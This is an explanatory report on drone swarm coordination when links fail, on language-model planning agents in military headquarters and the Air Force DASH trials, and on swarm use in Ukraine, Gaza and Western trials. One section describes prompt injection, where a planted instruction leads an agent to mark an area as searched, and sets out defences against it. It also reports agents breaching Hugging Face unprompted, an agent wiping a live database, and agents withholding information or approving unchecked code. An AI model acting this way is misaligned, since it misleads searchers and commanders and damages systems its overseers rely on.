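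Swarm members that cannot reach each other must either wait or act on information that may differ. An example proves this. Nine drones are searching a valley, and a ridge cuts five of them off from the other four. One of the five searches cell 7 and records it as empty. Later, one of the four must determine whether any drone has searched cell 7. It has received the same messages as it would have if no drone had searched the cell, so any program that answers must answer "unsearched", which is wrong. The program can avoid this error only by not answering until contact returns.

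A drone without a clock cannot tell a lost message from a late one. A clock helps a little, because the drone can wait for a fixed time and then assume that the message is lost. In Gilbert and Lynch's version, it waits for twice the longest delivery time plus the time the other side needs to process a message. If delivery takes up to two seconds and processing takes one, the drone waits five seconds and then falls back on the last information it has. Its answers can then be out of date only when some messages do not arrive.

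A drone can easily wait five seconds to choose its next cell, but it should never wait for the network before avoiding a collision, because at 8 metres per second it covers 40 metres in that time. Designers can decide separately for each function whether the drones wait. In a search, acting on outdated information usually leads to a duplicated visit, which does less harm than waiting. But the drones should wait before a step that must not happen twice, such as dropping the only first-aid kit.

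A majority rule is one compromise. The five drones may reassign work because they are more than half of the nine, while the four finish their own cells and take on nothing new. Two separate groups cannot both have a majority, so their orders cannot conflict. But if the ridge splits the swarm into three groups of three, no group may change the plan.

### A recall that reaches half the group

The search leader now recalls all nine drones because a rescue helicopter is about to enter the valley. Five receive the order and acknowledge it. The other four keep flying, but the leader cannot be sure of that, because the missing acknowledgements could mean that the order was lost or that only the replies were. The helicopter has to wait in either case.

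Gilbert and Lynch describe a scheme that limits the damage. A central computer numbers each new instruction, so an old order cannot replace a newer one, and resends it until every member has acknowledged it. Once messages flow again, every member receives the latest instruction within a fixed time. But the scheme does not limit how long the partition lasts. If the four drones stay behind the ridge for 20 minutes, the recall takes at least 20 minutes. The five that heard it might lengthen the delay by landing at once, since one of them could have climbed above the ridge and relayed the order.

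A designer can instead make each drone's permission to fly expire after five minutes unless the leader renews it, which the leader normally does every minute. To recall the group, the leader stops renewing the permission, and every drone starts for home within five minutes, even if it hears nothing. However, any loss of contact longer than five minutes also ends a search that was going well. Shortening the permission speeds up recall but causes more needless returns.

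### Hold, return, continue or hand over

When permission runs out or the link fails, the drone needs a rule for what to do next. The table compares three rules for a drone that has 20 minutes of battery left, is five minutes from base and needs five minutes to search a cell. Hovering is assumed to use as much power as flying.

| Rule | Search time lost if the link returns after 3 minutes | Cells searched if it never returns | Landing time if it never returns |
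|---|---|---|---|
| Hold position | 3 minutes | 0 | 20 minutes |
| Return to base | 6 minutes | 0 | 5 minutes |
| Continue for up to 10 minutes | 0 | 2 | 15 minutes |

Holding does little harm when interruptions are short, and it keeps relays in their expected positions. Pasika, a system from the Ukrainian company Sine Engineering, uses holding as a normal stage of a mission. According to The Straits Times, the drones fly to a set area and orbit there until the operator gives them instructions. Over a long interruption, holding is the worst of the three, because the drone uses up its battery and finds nothing. It may also be hovering in the radio shadow that cut it off, and it is still an obstacle for the helicopter crew.

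Returning gets a drone out of the valley soonest and usually brings it back into radio range. According to RUSI's commentary, it is technically easy to have drones turn back or take another route when they meet interference. But a drone may be relaying signals for others. If the one above the ridge loses contact with the leader and goes home, those behind it lose their connection too and also return, so one brief interruption can send every drone in the valley home.

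Continuing the mission after the link fails gets the most work done, so it appeals to anyone who wants speed. But nobody can then correct or recall the drone until it reaches its limits, so those limits have to be strict enough for the worst case. They can cover time, area and permitted actions, and limits on time and area also matter in law. A drone that may only take photographs can safely have wide limits, but one that carries something to drop should probably lose permission to drop it as soon as the link fails.

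A drone needs a radio link to hand over control to a person, so handover can help a drone that is confused or has a weak connection, but not one that is completely cut off. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes a planned handover for cargo drones. Software calculates routes for the group, the drones fly them without satellite navigation, and the operator takes manual control only in the last minutes. The ministry credits the system with helping one battalion double its deliveries within a month, but one month's total doesn't show how much of the increase came from the software. The operator can switch between drones with one click but can fly only one at a time, so if several need help at once, the others have to wait. Hills and buildings also tend to weaken radio links to low-flying drones, so the operator takes over where the connection may be worst.

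Designers can combine the rules. A drone might finish its current cell, climb and hold for three minutes to try to regain contact, and then return home.

### Coordination by wing colour

Drones in a swarm can also coordinate with little radio contact by watching one another. The best-known example is the V2U, a Russian attack drone that Ukrainian military intelligence says can search for and select targets by itself. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) relays an account by Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist who has inspected recovered V2Us. He said that in May 2025 seven of them formed a circle over a village in the Kharkiv region before diving at vehicles and at people near a market. Distinct colours on their wings apparently helped them recognise each other and stay in formation.

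The Economist article adds that each colour has a place in a queue. The second drone watches the first and takes over its task if the first misses. If a drone loses sight of its predecessor, it may jump the queue and pull its followers with it.

This is a partition on a small scale. A drone that loses sight of the one ahead cannot tell whether that drone has finished, failed or gone behind a cloud, so it too must wait or act on a guess. The queue makes the problem worse because every drone depends on the one before it. If each of six followers has a 95% chance of keeping its predecessor in view, independently of the others, the whole queue of seven stays connected only about 74% of the time. With 20 drones, the figure is 38%.

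Watching several neighbours is safer than watching one. In *Evaluating Vision-Based Drone Swarms Performance under Visual Occlusions*, Smovzhenko and Pysarenko simulated swarms whose members block each other's view. Larger groups kept formation best when each drone chose its neighbours by Delaunay triangulation, which joins nearby points into a net of triangles and so tends to give each drone neighbours on several sides.

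The evidence about the V2U is thin. Ukrainian military intelligence did not say whether the drones swarm, and the Long War Journal only presumed that they could contact each other by radio. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* retells the same incident but mentions coloured markings on only one of the seven drones. An operator can fly a V2U by hand over a mobile-phone link, so outside observers may mistake a person's decisions for the group's. The description may also be out of date. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Integrates Chinese Mesh Modems into V2U Strike Drones* says Beskrestnov reported in February 2026 that V2Us now carried Chinese-made mesh modems, each of which could relay signals for other drones nearby.

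## Software agents that plan and recommend in headquarters

Software agents in a headquarters seldom lose contact with one another. They run on servers with steady power and fast cables, so messages take milliseconds and the sender can resend any that are lost. Their difficulty is that they read and write ordinary language, whereas drones mostly exchange numbers, such as positions and bids. A written report can be vague, out of date or copied from another report. Newer agents use large language models, which learn to produce text from huge amounts of existing text and can also call other programs.

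### One report, from flag to options

Suppose five agents work in the headquarters of the search for the missing hiker. The first reads everything that comes in, including emails, phone transcripts and mountain hut logs. At 14:20 it flags a call from a hut warden who saw a man in a red jacket walking towards the east side of the valley. The second agent checks this against other sources and finds a police log entry about a man in a red jacket heading east. It treats the two records as separate sightings and passes on its estimate of where the hiker is.

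The third agent drafts two courses of action. Option A sends all nine drones to the east side. If the hiker is there, they find him in 20 minutes. If he is on the west side, they have to return for fresh batteries first and find him after 80 minutes. Option B splits the drones between the two sides and takes about 40 minutes wherever he is. The fourth agent simulates each option thousands of times, placing the hiker east or west according to the second agent's estimate. The fifth puts the options and their average times on one page, and the search leader chooses.

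The estimated chance that the hiker went east determines which option looks better. Before the call, the team thought east and west equally likely. Many walkers wear red jackets, so a sighting like this one is only 1.5 times as likely if he went east as if he went west. One such sighting raises the chance that he is in the east to 60%, and a second, independent one raises it to 69%. Option B is better at 60%, when option A takes 44 minutes on average, but option A is better at 69%, when it takes 38.

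The warden had also phoned the police, so both records describe the same sighting. The agents have counted it twice and recommend the wrong option. Drones make the same mistake when they treat a neighbour's estimate as a new reading. Running more simulations does not help, because every simulated search starts from the same 69%. The search leader can catch the error by asking where the police got their information, but only if the page lists the sources and she has time to ask.

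The early part of this chain suits a decentralised system. An agent can run next to each store of data, check it on its own schedule and send on only what it flags. If one of these agents stops, the others carry on. Checking agents can also query one another directly, much as drones exchange bids. The later steps of drafting, simulating and presenting each need the finished output of the step before, so designers usually run them through an orchestrator. The orchestrator starts each agent when its input is ready, controls which databases that agent can open and records its output. If the orchestrator fails, the gathering agents go on flagging reports, but no options reach the search leader.

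### COA-GPT and Thunderforge

An early test of language models for this work used a single model instead of a network. Goecks and Waytowich (2024), in *COA-GPT*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo a mission, a terrain description, a list of units with their positions and excerpts from military doctrine. The model returned several courses of action, each with a name, a purpose and an order for every unit, and the program drew them on a map. An officer could pick one and type corrections. The model produced the first options in seconds, and a final plan took a few minutes, including the officer's corrections. The program then simulated the approved plan several times and reported how it scored.

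Goecks and Waytowich, of the US Army Research Laboratory, tested COA-GPT on a modified map of the strategy game StarCraft II, in which one side has to cross a river by four bridges. They report that it produced sound plans faster than a human expert and programs trained by trial and error. But the setting removed much of what makes planning hard. The model received the exact position of every enemy unit, the enemy followed fixed rules, and each friendly unit carried out its first order until the simulation ended. The "human feedback" consisted of two comments that the researchers wrote in advance and used for every plan.

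The scoring was also crude. A plan gained 10 points for each unit that advanced over a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and forfeited 10 for each unit that retreated over a bridge or was lost. A unit that crossed a bridge, destroyed one enemy unit and was then lost still earned the plan 10 points, so a high score does not show that a commander would have accepted the plan.

Thunderforge was an attempt to bring such research into working headquarters. In March 2025, the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, chose the company Scale AI to lead the project, with Anduril and Microsoft as partners. Its agents were meant to help planners at the US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe draft plans and test them in simulations. The announcement gave no measured results.

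### The Pentagon's Agent Network

The Pentagon launched a larger programme, Agent Network, on 25 June 2026. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office leads the work with the US commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America. The contractors named in the release are Palantir, which also integrates Maven, and Lumbra, which supplies orchestration software. Agent Network is therefore probably at least partly centralised, despite its name, although the Pentagon has not published its design.

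MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, reported that the first uses of Agent Network would be military decision-making and "predictive targeting". The Pentagon eventually wants to offer agents over a common network so that individual units don't have to build their own. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's website describes the scope as everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", where the "kill chain" is the steps from finding a target to striking it. According to the release, Agent Network does not select or strike targets autonomously, and commanders remain in charge of every decision.

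The release does not specify when the count of seconds starts or how long the same work took before. The Pentagon promises "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" during development and use, but gives no results and no standard the agents have to meet. The system may have been less complete at launch than the release implies. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office describes a phased approach that starts with a framework for agents and deploys the first targeting agents "within the first year".

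Some doubts about Agent Network concern the basic limits of language models. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* cites an argument that Vishal Sikka, a former chief executive of the software company SAP, made in July 2025. A model performs a limited number of operations for each token, the word or piece of a word that it reads or writes. Sikka argues that if a task needs more operations than this limit allows, the model cannot compute the answer and may produce a made-up one. Comparing every order in which a drone could visit ten areas would be an example, since there are about 3.6 million possible orders.

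This limits a model working alone more than it limits an agent, which can write a short conventional program to compare all 3.6 million routes or pass the problem to existing planning software. The agent still has to describe the problem correctly. If it leaves out the ridge that drones have to fly round, the program will find the best route for a valley without that ridge.

Defense One also quotes Illia Pashkov, the founder of SINT Labs, who has watched agents do weeks of analysts' work in an afternoon. He warned of confident agents running without a record of their actions or a person responsible for the decision, and pointed to a company whose agent had wiped a live database. An intelligence security official at the Pentagon, who does not work on Agent Network, described enthusiasm for letting people build their own agents, but said that tracking each one's performance is a major challenge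 and that governing them all will be nearly impossible. A common network could make oversight easier if it gave one office a list of every agent and its permissions, but only if units stopped running agents outside it.

Army Cyber Command, which operates and defends the Army's networks and also conducts attacks, has described its checks in more detail. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said that each team of agents reports daily to a human team, and that people check the agents' work and retrain them when necessary. According to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026), he also said that a human was in the loop for all the work, and that the command would let agents do more alone as they proved themselves. Reviewing work daily is a different safeguard from approving each action. An agent that finishes one job a minute completes 1,440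 between daily reviews, so most of its mistakes would happen before a reviewer could stop them, although the review could still improve later work.

### What the Air Force measured

The most detailed public comparisons of people and planning software come from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) experiments. Companies and an Air Force software team build tools in a week or two. Air battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during a battle, then try the tools in simulated combat in Las Vegas. Each of the three experiments in 2025 covered one step of the Air Force's planning model. A larger experiment, MASH, combined the three steps in May 2026.

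| Experiment | Task | People alone | With software | Share judged usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 | Decide what could be done about something detected | No time published | Decisions seven times as fast | Error rates about equal |
| DASH 2 | Match weapons to targets | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | 70% for one tool |
| DASH 3 | Draft full courses of action | About 19 minutes | Under 1 minute | 97% for the best tool, 48% for people |
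| MASH | All three steps in sequence | One task in 50–60 minutes | Five or six in the same time, by one officer's account | None published |

In the first experiment, in April 2025, the battle managers had to work out which actions were possible, permissible and desirable in cases that called for a strike, a rescue or a resupply. They first played a scenario with their usual tools, then a similar one with the new software. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that, in an initial analysis, the teams' average decision time fell sevenfold. The software also responded to more than twice as many problems as people alone and produced three times as many valid solutions. Practice on the first scenario may have contributed to the sevenfold improvement, but it probably cannot explain all of it.

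The second experiment produced several figures for speed. Major General Robert Claude gave reporters the times in the table, from which Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated that the software was about 400 times as fast, measured in plans per minute. The time to deliver a set of plans fell by a factor of 120, and the sets were about three times as large. *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) quotes Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the experiments, as saying that recommendations came only 16 times as fast. The three figures evidently measure different things, and the Air Force has not published the data needed to reconcile them.

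Accounts of the plans' quality also differ. *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy*, the Air Force's own article by Henley, describes the software as about as accurate as people. Claude said that the plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". Both can be true if the human plans had flaws too. Claude described the software's errors as subtle, such as choosing a sensor unsuited to the weather, and expected that people would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future. Henley reports that in one case a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. This suggests that the developers could have fixed many of the errors easily once somebody had noticed them.

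Checking can use up much of the time saved. If an officer needs two minutes to check a plan, checking ten takes 20 minutes, longer than people needed to write three. The officer could instead stop at the first valid plan. If 70% of plans are valid, that takes 1.4 checks on average, or just under three minutes, which preserves most of the time saved, but the other plans then add little. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, roughly 300 for each problem, and no staff could read them all. Another program has to rank them, so the result depends on how well it does that.

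In the third experiment, assessors judged 97% of the best tool's courses of action viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of those that people wrote. The tasks ranged from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled, drifting ship. Ohlund said that nobody saw the software invent facts, a common fault of language models.

Ohlund gave Breaking Defense several reasons not to generalise from this result. The organisers deliberately took the battle managers outside their normal training and put them under time pressure. One participant, with two years' training, had no experience with electronic warfare. For security reasons, participants used unclassified approximations of the classified systems and data they normally work with. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, including tables of how well various weapons work, and people forgot or misremembered parts of them.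 The company behind the 97% had reformatted every spreadsheet and translated the written instructions into a form its software could use. The published time of less than a minute apparently excludes this preparation.

The comparison is also lopsided because it sets the best of several tools against the typical human result. The Air Force has not published the other tools' scores. A fairer test would compare the average tool with the average team, or choose the best tool in one set of scenarios and score it in another. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense reports how the assessors decided a plan was viable, or whether they knew which plans came from software. The simulation could not fully represent bad weather, which had caused the kind of error Claude described, so organisers added it by hand. One participant called some of the outputs "80% solutions" and good starting points, which seems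 a more realistic summary than 97%. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

MASH tested whether such tools could work in sequence. One tool recommended actions, another matched them to available forces, and a third added the supporting aircraft and other help the plan would need. Different companies had built the tools, and an orchestrator from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them. Battle managers used and judged the software while the developers sat directly behind them. Henley reports in *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint* that the developers changed the tools quickly in response, and that the volume and quality of plans rose sharply in the second week. This arrangement is useful for improving software, but it is a poor way to measure performance because the battle managers had helped to shape the tools they were judging.

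The figure of five or six tasks an hour comes from one captain. Ohlund said initial trends again showed much faster decisions, but the Air Force was still analysing the data when DefenseScoop published *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* in July 2026.

That month the Air Force ran another DASH, in which competing companies' tools again worked through the government's orchestrator. Henley's Air Force account, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, mentions software that showed operators and developers the results of each trial as soon as it ended, but it doesn't give any times or the share of plans that were valid. The Air Force Research Laboratory built the orchestrator and also collected or analysed the performance data in several of these experiments, so it helped to evaluate a system that used its own software. An outside evaluator with access to every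 plan, including the rejected ones, would make the results much more convincing.

### How errors add up in a chain

A whole plan can be much less accurate than each step that produces it. Suppose each of the five agents in the search headquarters does its part correctly 95% of the time. If their errors are independent, nobody checks the work and any one error spoils the result, the final page is right 0.95⁵, or 77%, of the time. For the page to be right 95% of the time, each agent would have to be right 99% of the time. For a chain of three tools, as in MASH, 97% accuracy at each step gives 91% overall, and 70% gives 34%.

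Checks between steps greatly reduce errors. If a check catches and corrects four out of five errors, each agent's uncorrected error rate falls from 5% to 1%, and the chain is right 95% of the time. But the check must catch errors that the agent misses, and a second copy of the same model may misread the warden's call in the same way as the first.

The same problem limits voting. If three agents answer the same question independently and each is right 95% of the time, the majority is right 99.3% of the time. But if four out of every five errors are shared, because copies of one model had the same training and misinterpret the same reports, the majority is right only about 96% of the time, hardly better than one agent. Adding voters doesn't help, because they all make the shared errors too. Shared errors do less harm in a chain than in a vote. If all five agents in the search headquarters failed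 on the same cases, the chain would be right 95% of the time instead of 77%.

Using different models reduces the overlap in agents' errors but doesn't remove it. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues compared several hundred models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options per question, wrong answers picked at random would match only a third of the time. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. A headquarters that buys its agents from three suppliers therefore gets fewer than three independent opinions, particularly if all the agents read the same reports.

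### How teams of agents fail

Teams of agents also fail in how they work together, which the arithmetic leaves out because it counts an agent's answer only as right or wrong. Cemri, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, examined records of popular agent systems doing tasks such as programming and mathematics, and identified 14 kinds of failure. A little over two fifths of the failures came from the system's design, for example an agent that repeated finished steps or didn't recognise when to stop. About a third came from poor coordination, as when one agent withheld information or ignored information from another. In the rest, checks on the result were missing, incomplete or wrong.

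In one case, an agent learned that a login required a phone number as the username but did not tell its supervising agent, which kept trying the wrong username without asking for the right one. In another, a team of agents wrote a chess program and approved it because the code ran, without checking that it followed the rules of chess. A similar check in a headquarters would confirm that a plan has every required heading, but not that its aircraft can reach the area.

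Cemri and colleagues tried clearer role descriptions and a different arrangement of the agents. These changes raised one system's success rate by roughly 15 percentage points at best, and the system still failed on many tasks. Most of the systems used models from the GPT-4o generation, which are well behind the best available. Better models probably follow instructions more accurately, but a better model does not by itself give an agent information that another agent has failed to pass on.

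Whether to use a team of agents depends on the task, according to *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, which Yubin Kim, Gu, Park and colleagues published in December 2025. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team in 180 combinations of model, arrangement and task, keeping the tools and computing budgets the same. In the first kind of team, the agents worked separately and a program only collected their answers. In the second, a central agent coordinated the work. In the third, the agents discussed the work among themselves, and the fourth combined central coordination with discussion.

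Central coordination improved performance by about 81% on a financial analysis task that agents could divide into parallel parts. On a planning task in which each step changed what was possible next, every kind of team did 39–70% worse than a single agent. Agents that discussed the work with each other had a modest advantage in searching the web. Teams brought little benefit, or did harm, once a single agent could complete about 45% of a task's cases.

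The arrangement of the agents also affected how much errors grew. By Yubin Kim and colleagues' measure, errors grew 17.2-fold relative to a single agent when the agents worked separately, 7.8-fold when they discussed the work, and 4.4-fold under a central coordinator, which could catch some mistakes before passing results on. These figures are not multiples of the share of tasks failed, since a single agent that failed one task in ten could not fail 17 times as often. The ranking of the arrangements is therefore more informative than the figures, and it may change with newer models or other tasks.

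These results suggest a mixed design for the search headquarters. Several agents could check the police log, the car park and the phone records in parallel, while a coordinator compares the sources of their information. One capable agent might then draft the whole plan, because its parts depend on each other. This would also reduce the number of handovers at which information can be lost. However, the headquarters would depend more on the coordinator and the drafting agent, so it needs a way to carry on if either fails.

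### Planted instructions and unplanned attacks

An opponent can cause errors by planting instructions in material that an agent will read. A language model receives its orders and the documents it is working on as one stream of text, and has no fully reliable way to tell them apart. If a message to a search team's public address contains an instruction to mark the west side of the search area as searched, an agent asked only to summarise the message might do so. If agents work in a chain, the next one may receive the false result as another agent's finding, with no sign that it came from an outside message.

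Designers can limit the damage from such mistakes even if they cannot prevent them all. An agent that reads outside messages should not have permission to change the map or give other agents orders. Each claim should include a link to its original source, like the labels on the drones' sightings. These links would also have shown that the warden's call was counted twice. These precautions slow the system a little, and they work only if the agents cannot get round them.

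In 2026, AI agents breached the infrastructure of the AI company Hugging Face without being instructed to attack anything, according to Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026). A headquarters therefore cannot rely on an agent to do only what it is ordered to do. The system that holds the map should reject changes from any agent that lacks permission to make them.

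## What swarms have done in trials and in war

The US Air Force has timed its planning software against people, but no one has published a measured decision time for any of the main swarm cases below. Several accounts also omit how many machines flew or what the machines decided among themselves.

| Date | Operator and system | Machines | What they decided among themselves | What people decided | Who gave the account | Decision time measured? |
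|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | US Department of Defense, Perdix | 103 | Formation, and how to adapt when drones joined or left | Not stated | The Pentagon | No |
| December 2020 – May 2021 | US Air Force, Golden Horde | 2, then 4, then 6 | Which targets to attack, within preset rules | The rules; in the last test, also a new target | The laboratory that ran the tests | No |
| May 2021 | Israeli army, Gaza | Not stated | Unclear | Which targets to strike | Israeli and trade press | No, only "within minutes" |
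| November 2021 | DARPA, OFFSET | Over 300 | Which machine took a job | Missions and tactics | DARPA and its contractors | No, only the time for a search |
| From 2024 | Ukrainian forces, Swarmer | Usually 3, up to 8; 25 in tests | Which bomber acts, and when | Search area and order to engage | An officer and the company | No |
| By March 2026 | Ukrainian forces, Pasika | Not stated | Unclear; each drone plans its own route | Area, targets and time of attack | The company and one user | No |
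| 2026 | British Army test bed | 8 | Not stated in detail | Orders to the group | The government laboratory behind it | No |
| September 2026 | Lockheed Martin, CARI | Not stated | Shape of a defensive formation | Not stated | The company | No |
| By November 2026 | Ukrainian forces, multi-drone control | Not stated | Nothing reported | Area; manual flight at the end | The defence ministry | No |

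### American trials before 2022

Engineering students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) designed the small drone Perdix, and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory adapted it for military use. In October 2016, three fighter jets released 103 Perdix drones over China Lake, California. The Department of Defense credited the drones with collective decision-making, adaptive formation flying and "self-healing". William Roper, who directed the office behind the test, said the group had no leader and every drone communicated with every other. Taken literally, this means a fully connected network with 5,253 links.

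The announcement's figures show that the hardware could survive a rough launch, since the drones left the jets at 0.6 times the speed of sound and 10 degrees below zero. The department did not report what the drones had to decide together, how long they took or how many dropped out. The claim that they coordinated without a leader is plausible, but the release alone can't establish how well they did so.

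The Golden Horde tests are more informative because the first one went wrong. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) fitted guided bombs with radios and software so they could divide targets among themselves in flight. The software chose from "plays", behaviours that engineers had defined beforehand, and a mission planner loaded rules that limited what the bombs could do. In December 2020 an F-16 released two of the bombs over a test range in Florida. They established contact with each other and detected a satellite-navigation jammer. Their software determined from the rules that the jammer was not the most important target, and jointly selected two others.

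Neither bomb flew to the target it had selected. Somebody had loaded the wrong software, so the bombs' shared decision never reached their steering systems, and both flew to a fail-safe point that people had set in advance. The shared decision-making and the fallback worked, but the mission failed because of an ordinary connection inside each weapon. The second bomb didn't help because it had the same fault. AFRL still called the demonstration successful, which it was as a test of communication.

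Two months later, four bombs with corrected software assigned themselves to several targets and hit them at coordinated times, according to AFRL. The last test, in May 2021, used six bombs. AFRL (2021) reported that a ground station sent the group a new high-priority target in flight, two bombs struck one location together, and two more made synchronised strikes on separate targets. The account doesn't explain what the remaining two did. By then, the laboratory had cancelled plans to fly decoys and bombs together and was moving the work into a simulation called the Colosseum. After the first test, it had also said that it did not intend to field the technology on this type of bomb. The three flights, with twelve bombs in total, show that the method can work but are far too few to estimate its success rate.

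OFFSET was a much larger programme, which the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), a funder of high-risk military research, began in 2017 to give small infantry units swarms of up to 250 aircraft and ground vehicles for use in cities. Two contractors brought more than 300 machines to the final experiment at Fort Campbell in November 2021, according to DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021). Swarm commanders, as DARPA called them, chose tactics, and the software turned those tactics into jobs for individual machines. For example, if a commander asked for a map of a building, Raytheon's system picked the closest or most suitable machine without further instructions.

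According to the contractors' figures in C4ISRNET's *Contractors demonstrate single-user drone swarm at DARPA experiment*, one person controlled 130 real and 30 simulated drones with Raytheon's system, and another controlled 174 machines with Northrop Grumman's. Northrop said that its swarm took roughly 20 minutes to find about 600 items that DARPA had placed in the exercise. C4ISRNET does not report how many items there were in total, so the swarm may have found most of them or only a small share. It also does not report how many false alarms the swarm raised or how long soldiers would have needed.

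### Gaza, 2021

In May 2021 the Israeli army used what The Straits Times calls the first combat drone swarm to track down groups firing rockets from Gaza. A company of paratroopers that had exchanged its mortars for drones operated the swarm. Defense Update, a trade publication, reports that the company carried out more than 30 missions and destroyed dozens of targets, and that people at its command post assessed each target before an attack.

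Accounts differ on how much the drones did themselves. Defense Update says the swarms did everything from finding the enemy to checking the damage "within minutes". According to the drone news site UAS Vision, after a rocket launch, other armed aircraft or ground units attacked its source. A RealClearDefense article, quoted by the French aerospace network NAE, calls this a true swarm whose members made collective decisions, but admits that little is known about the event. The Straits Times says it is unclear how the drones communicated.

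Even if "within minutes" is accurate, the drones may account for only part of the speed. Defense Update reports that requests to attack could previously take hours to pass through higher headquarters, and that the new unit's commander could approve attacks himself. A company with that authority and a few ordinary drones might have saved most of the same time. Nobody published a comparison that would separate the two effects. The Israeli military has said little about swarming since, which led some specialists to suspect technical problems, and it declined to comment on them.

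### Small groups in Ukraine

The most detailed account of routine use in combat concerns Swarmer, the company that tested 25 drones together. A Wall Street Journal report, republished by To Vima as *AI Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield*, cites the company and a Ukrainian officer who said his unit had used Swarmer's software more than a hundred times. He normally used three drones, one to scout and two to carry small bombs, though other units had used as many as eight. A person assigns the search area and gives the command to engage. The scout maps a route for the bombers, and the drones decide which of them acts and when.

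*Drone Swarms Go to War*, a summary of the Journal's report by the education company DeepLearning.AI, adds that this choice depends on each bomber's distance from the target, battery charge and remaining munitions. Bids in a task auction are based on similar quantities, but the summary does not explain how the software combines them. Swarmer's chief executive, Serhii Kupriienko, says the drones can also adapt if one runs short of battery.

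What the person decides is harder to establish. In the officer's description, the operator tells the drones to engage an enemy position when they spot one, which could mean giving permission in advance. In the DeepLearning.AI summary, the operator orders each attack after seeing the target marked in the scout's video. Alex Fink, who heads the company in the United States, told the news agency AFP about two methods, as reported in The Standard's *Sci-fi or battlefield reality?*. In one, the drones fly to an area by themselves and human pilots take over to attack. In the other, operators select the targets and the drones do the rest. Fink said that the technology could not yet be trusted to judge what is a valid target, and that the company did not want it to make that judgement.

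According to the same summary, the operator can transmit to the group only once a minute, to reduce the enemy's chance of interfering. An operator who wants to abort may therefore have to wait up to a minute to send the order. This delay is a drawback of making the drones less dependent on their radio link, and it applies whichever method the operator uses.

Swarmer listed its shares on the Nasdaq in 2026, so it has an interest in these claims. The officer's evidence is more persuasive because he also described failures. At one stage the drones exchanged so much information that they overloaded their network. But he is a single user, and neither he nor the company published the missions' success rate.

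Other Ukrainian officials describe the technology as less mature. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the defence ministry's AI centre, told AFP that drone swarms were in a testing phase, and the deputy commander-in-chief, Andrii Lebedenko, said that projects existed but were not large-scale. RUSI likewise finds no use of swarms on a meaningful scale in Ukraine. These statements can be reconciled with the officer's account if a few units regularly use small groups of drones, but not with the DeepLearning.AI summary's claim that swarms have become a "battlefield staple".

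Pasika, the Sine Engineering system whose drones orbit an area until they receive instructions, leaves more to the operator. It handles communications and navigation for drones that a pilot would otherwise steer through an onboard camera, and each drone can plan its own path. The drones stay in radio contact while they wait, but the operator identifies the targets and decides when to attack. A National Guard operator with the call sign Samosud told the reporters that Pasika had been highly effective against massed assaults that might have moved too fast for drones sent one by one, but he gave no times or success rates.

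Ukraine's Ministry of Defence promotes a cargo system that is even less like a swarm. Its drones take off one after another, and a person flies each one's final stretch. The 108th Separate Assault Battalion, known as the Da Vinci Wolves, was one of the first units to use the system regularly and doubled its deliveries with it.

### Trials in Britain and the United States in 2026

The British Army's test bed consists of eight uncrewed aircraft. Dstl, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, developed it with industry and announced in September 2026 that soldiers had completed eight weeks of experiments. BlueBear, which belongs to Saab, and a group of companies led by Applied Intuition offered competing systems. The Army tried them on what Dstl calls representative battlefield tasks. It is mainly interested in surveillance and reconnaissance at first. Further trials will run into 2027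 and inform decisions on what to buy.

Eight weeks of use by soldiers is a better test than a one-day demonstration, because the soldiers have time to find out what annoys them and the equipment has time to break. Dstl's announcement is good evidence that the Army has a working platform for experiments. But Dstl did not publish which system did better, how often either completed its task or how many operators they needed, so the announcement is weak evidence of how much the platform helps.

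In a related trial in June, British, American and Australian troops tested swarm tactics on Salisbury Plain, according to the Romanian news agency Mediafax. They launched up to six drones at once to scan set areas, while software coordinated the mission and sent the images to the user. This resembles the search for the hiker, and it is probably the easiest kind of task to divide, since each drone can photograph its own area with little need to communicate with the others.

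Lockheed Martin (2026) demonstrated a harder task, defence against a hostile swarm, in September at T-REX, a US Army event for new technology. Its defensive drones, called CARI, take off from truck-mounted launchers and use data from a ground radar. The company says they formed a three-dimensional "wall" that blocked the swarm in real time. Mediafax reports that the defenders adjusted their formation as the attackers changed course and that, according to Lockheed, the formation kept working when some drones briefly lost their connection.

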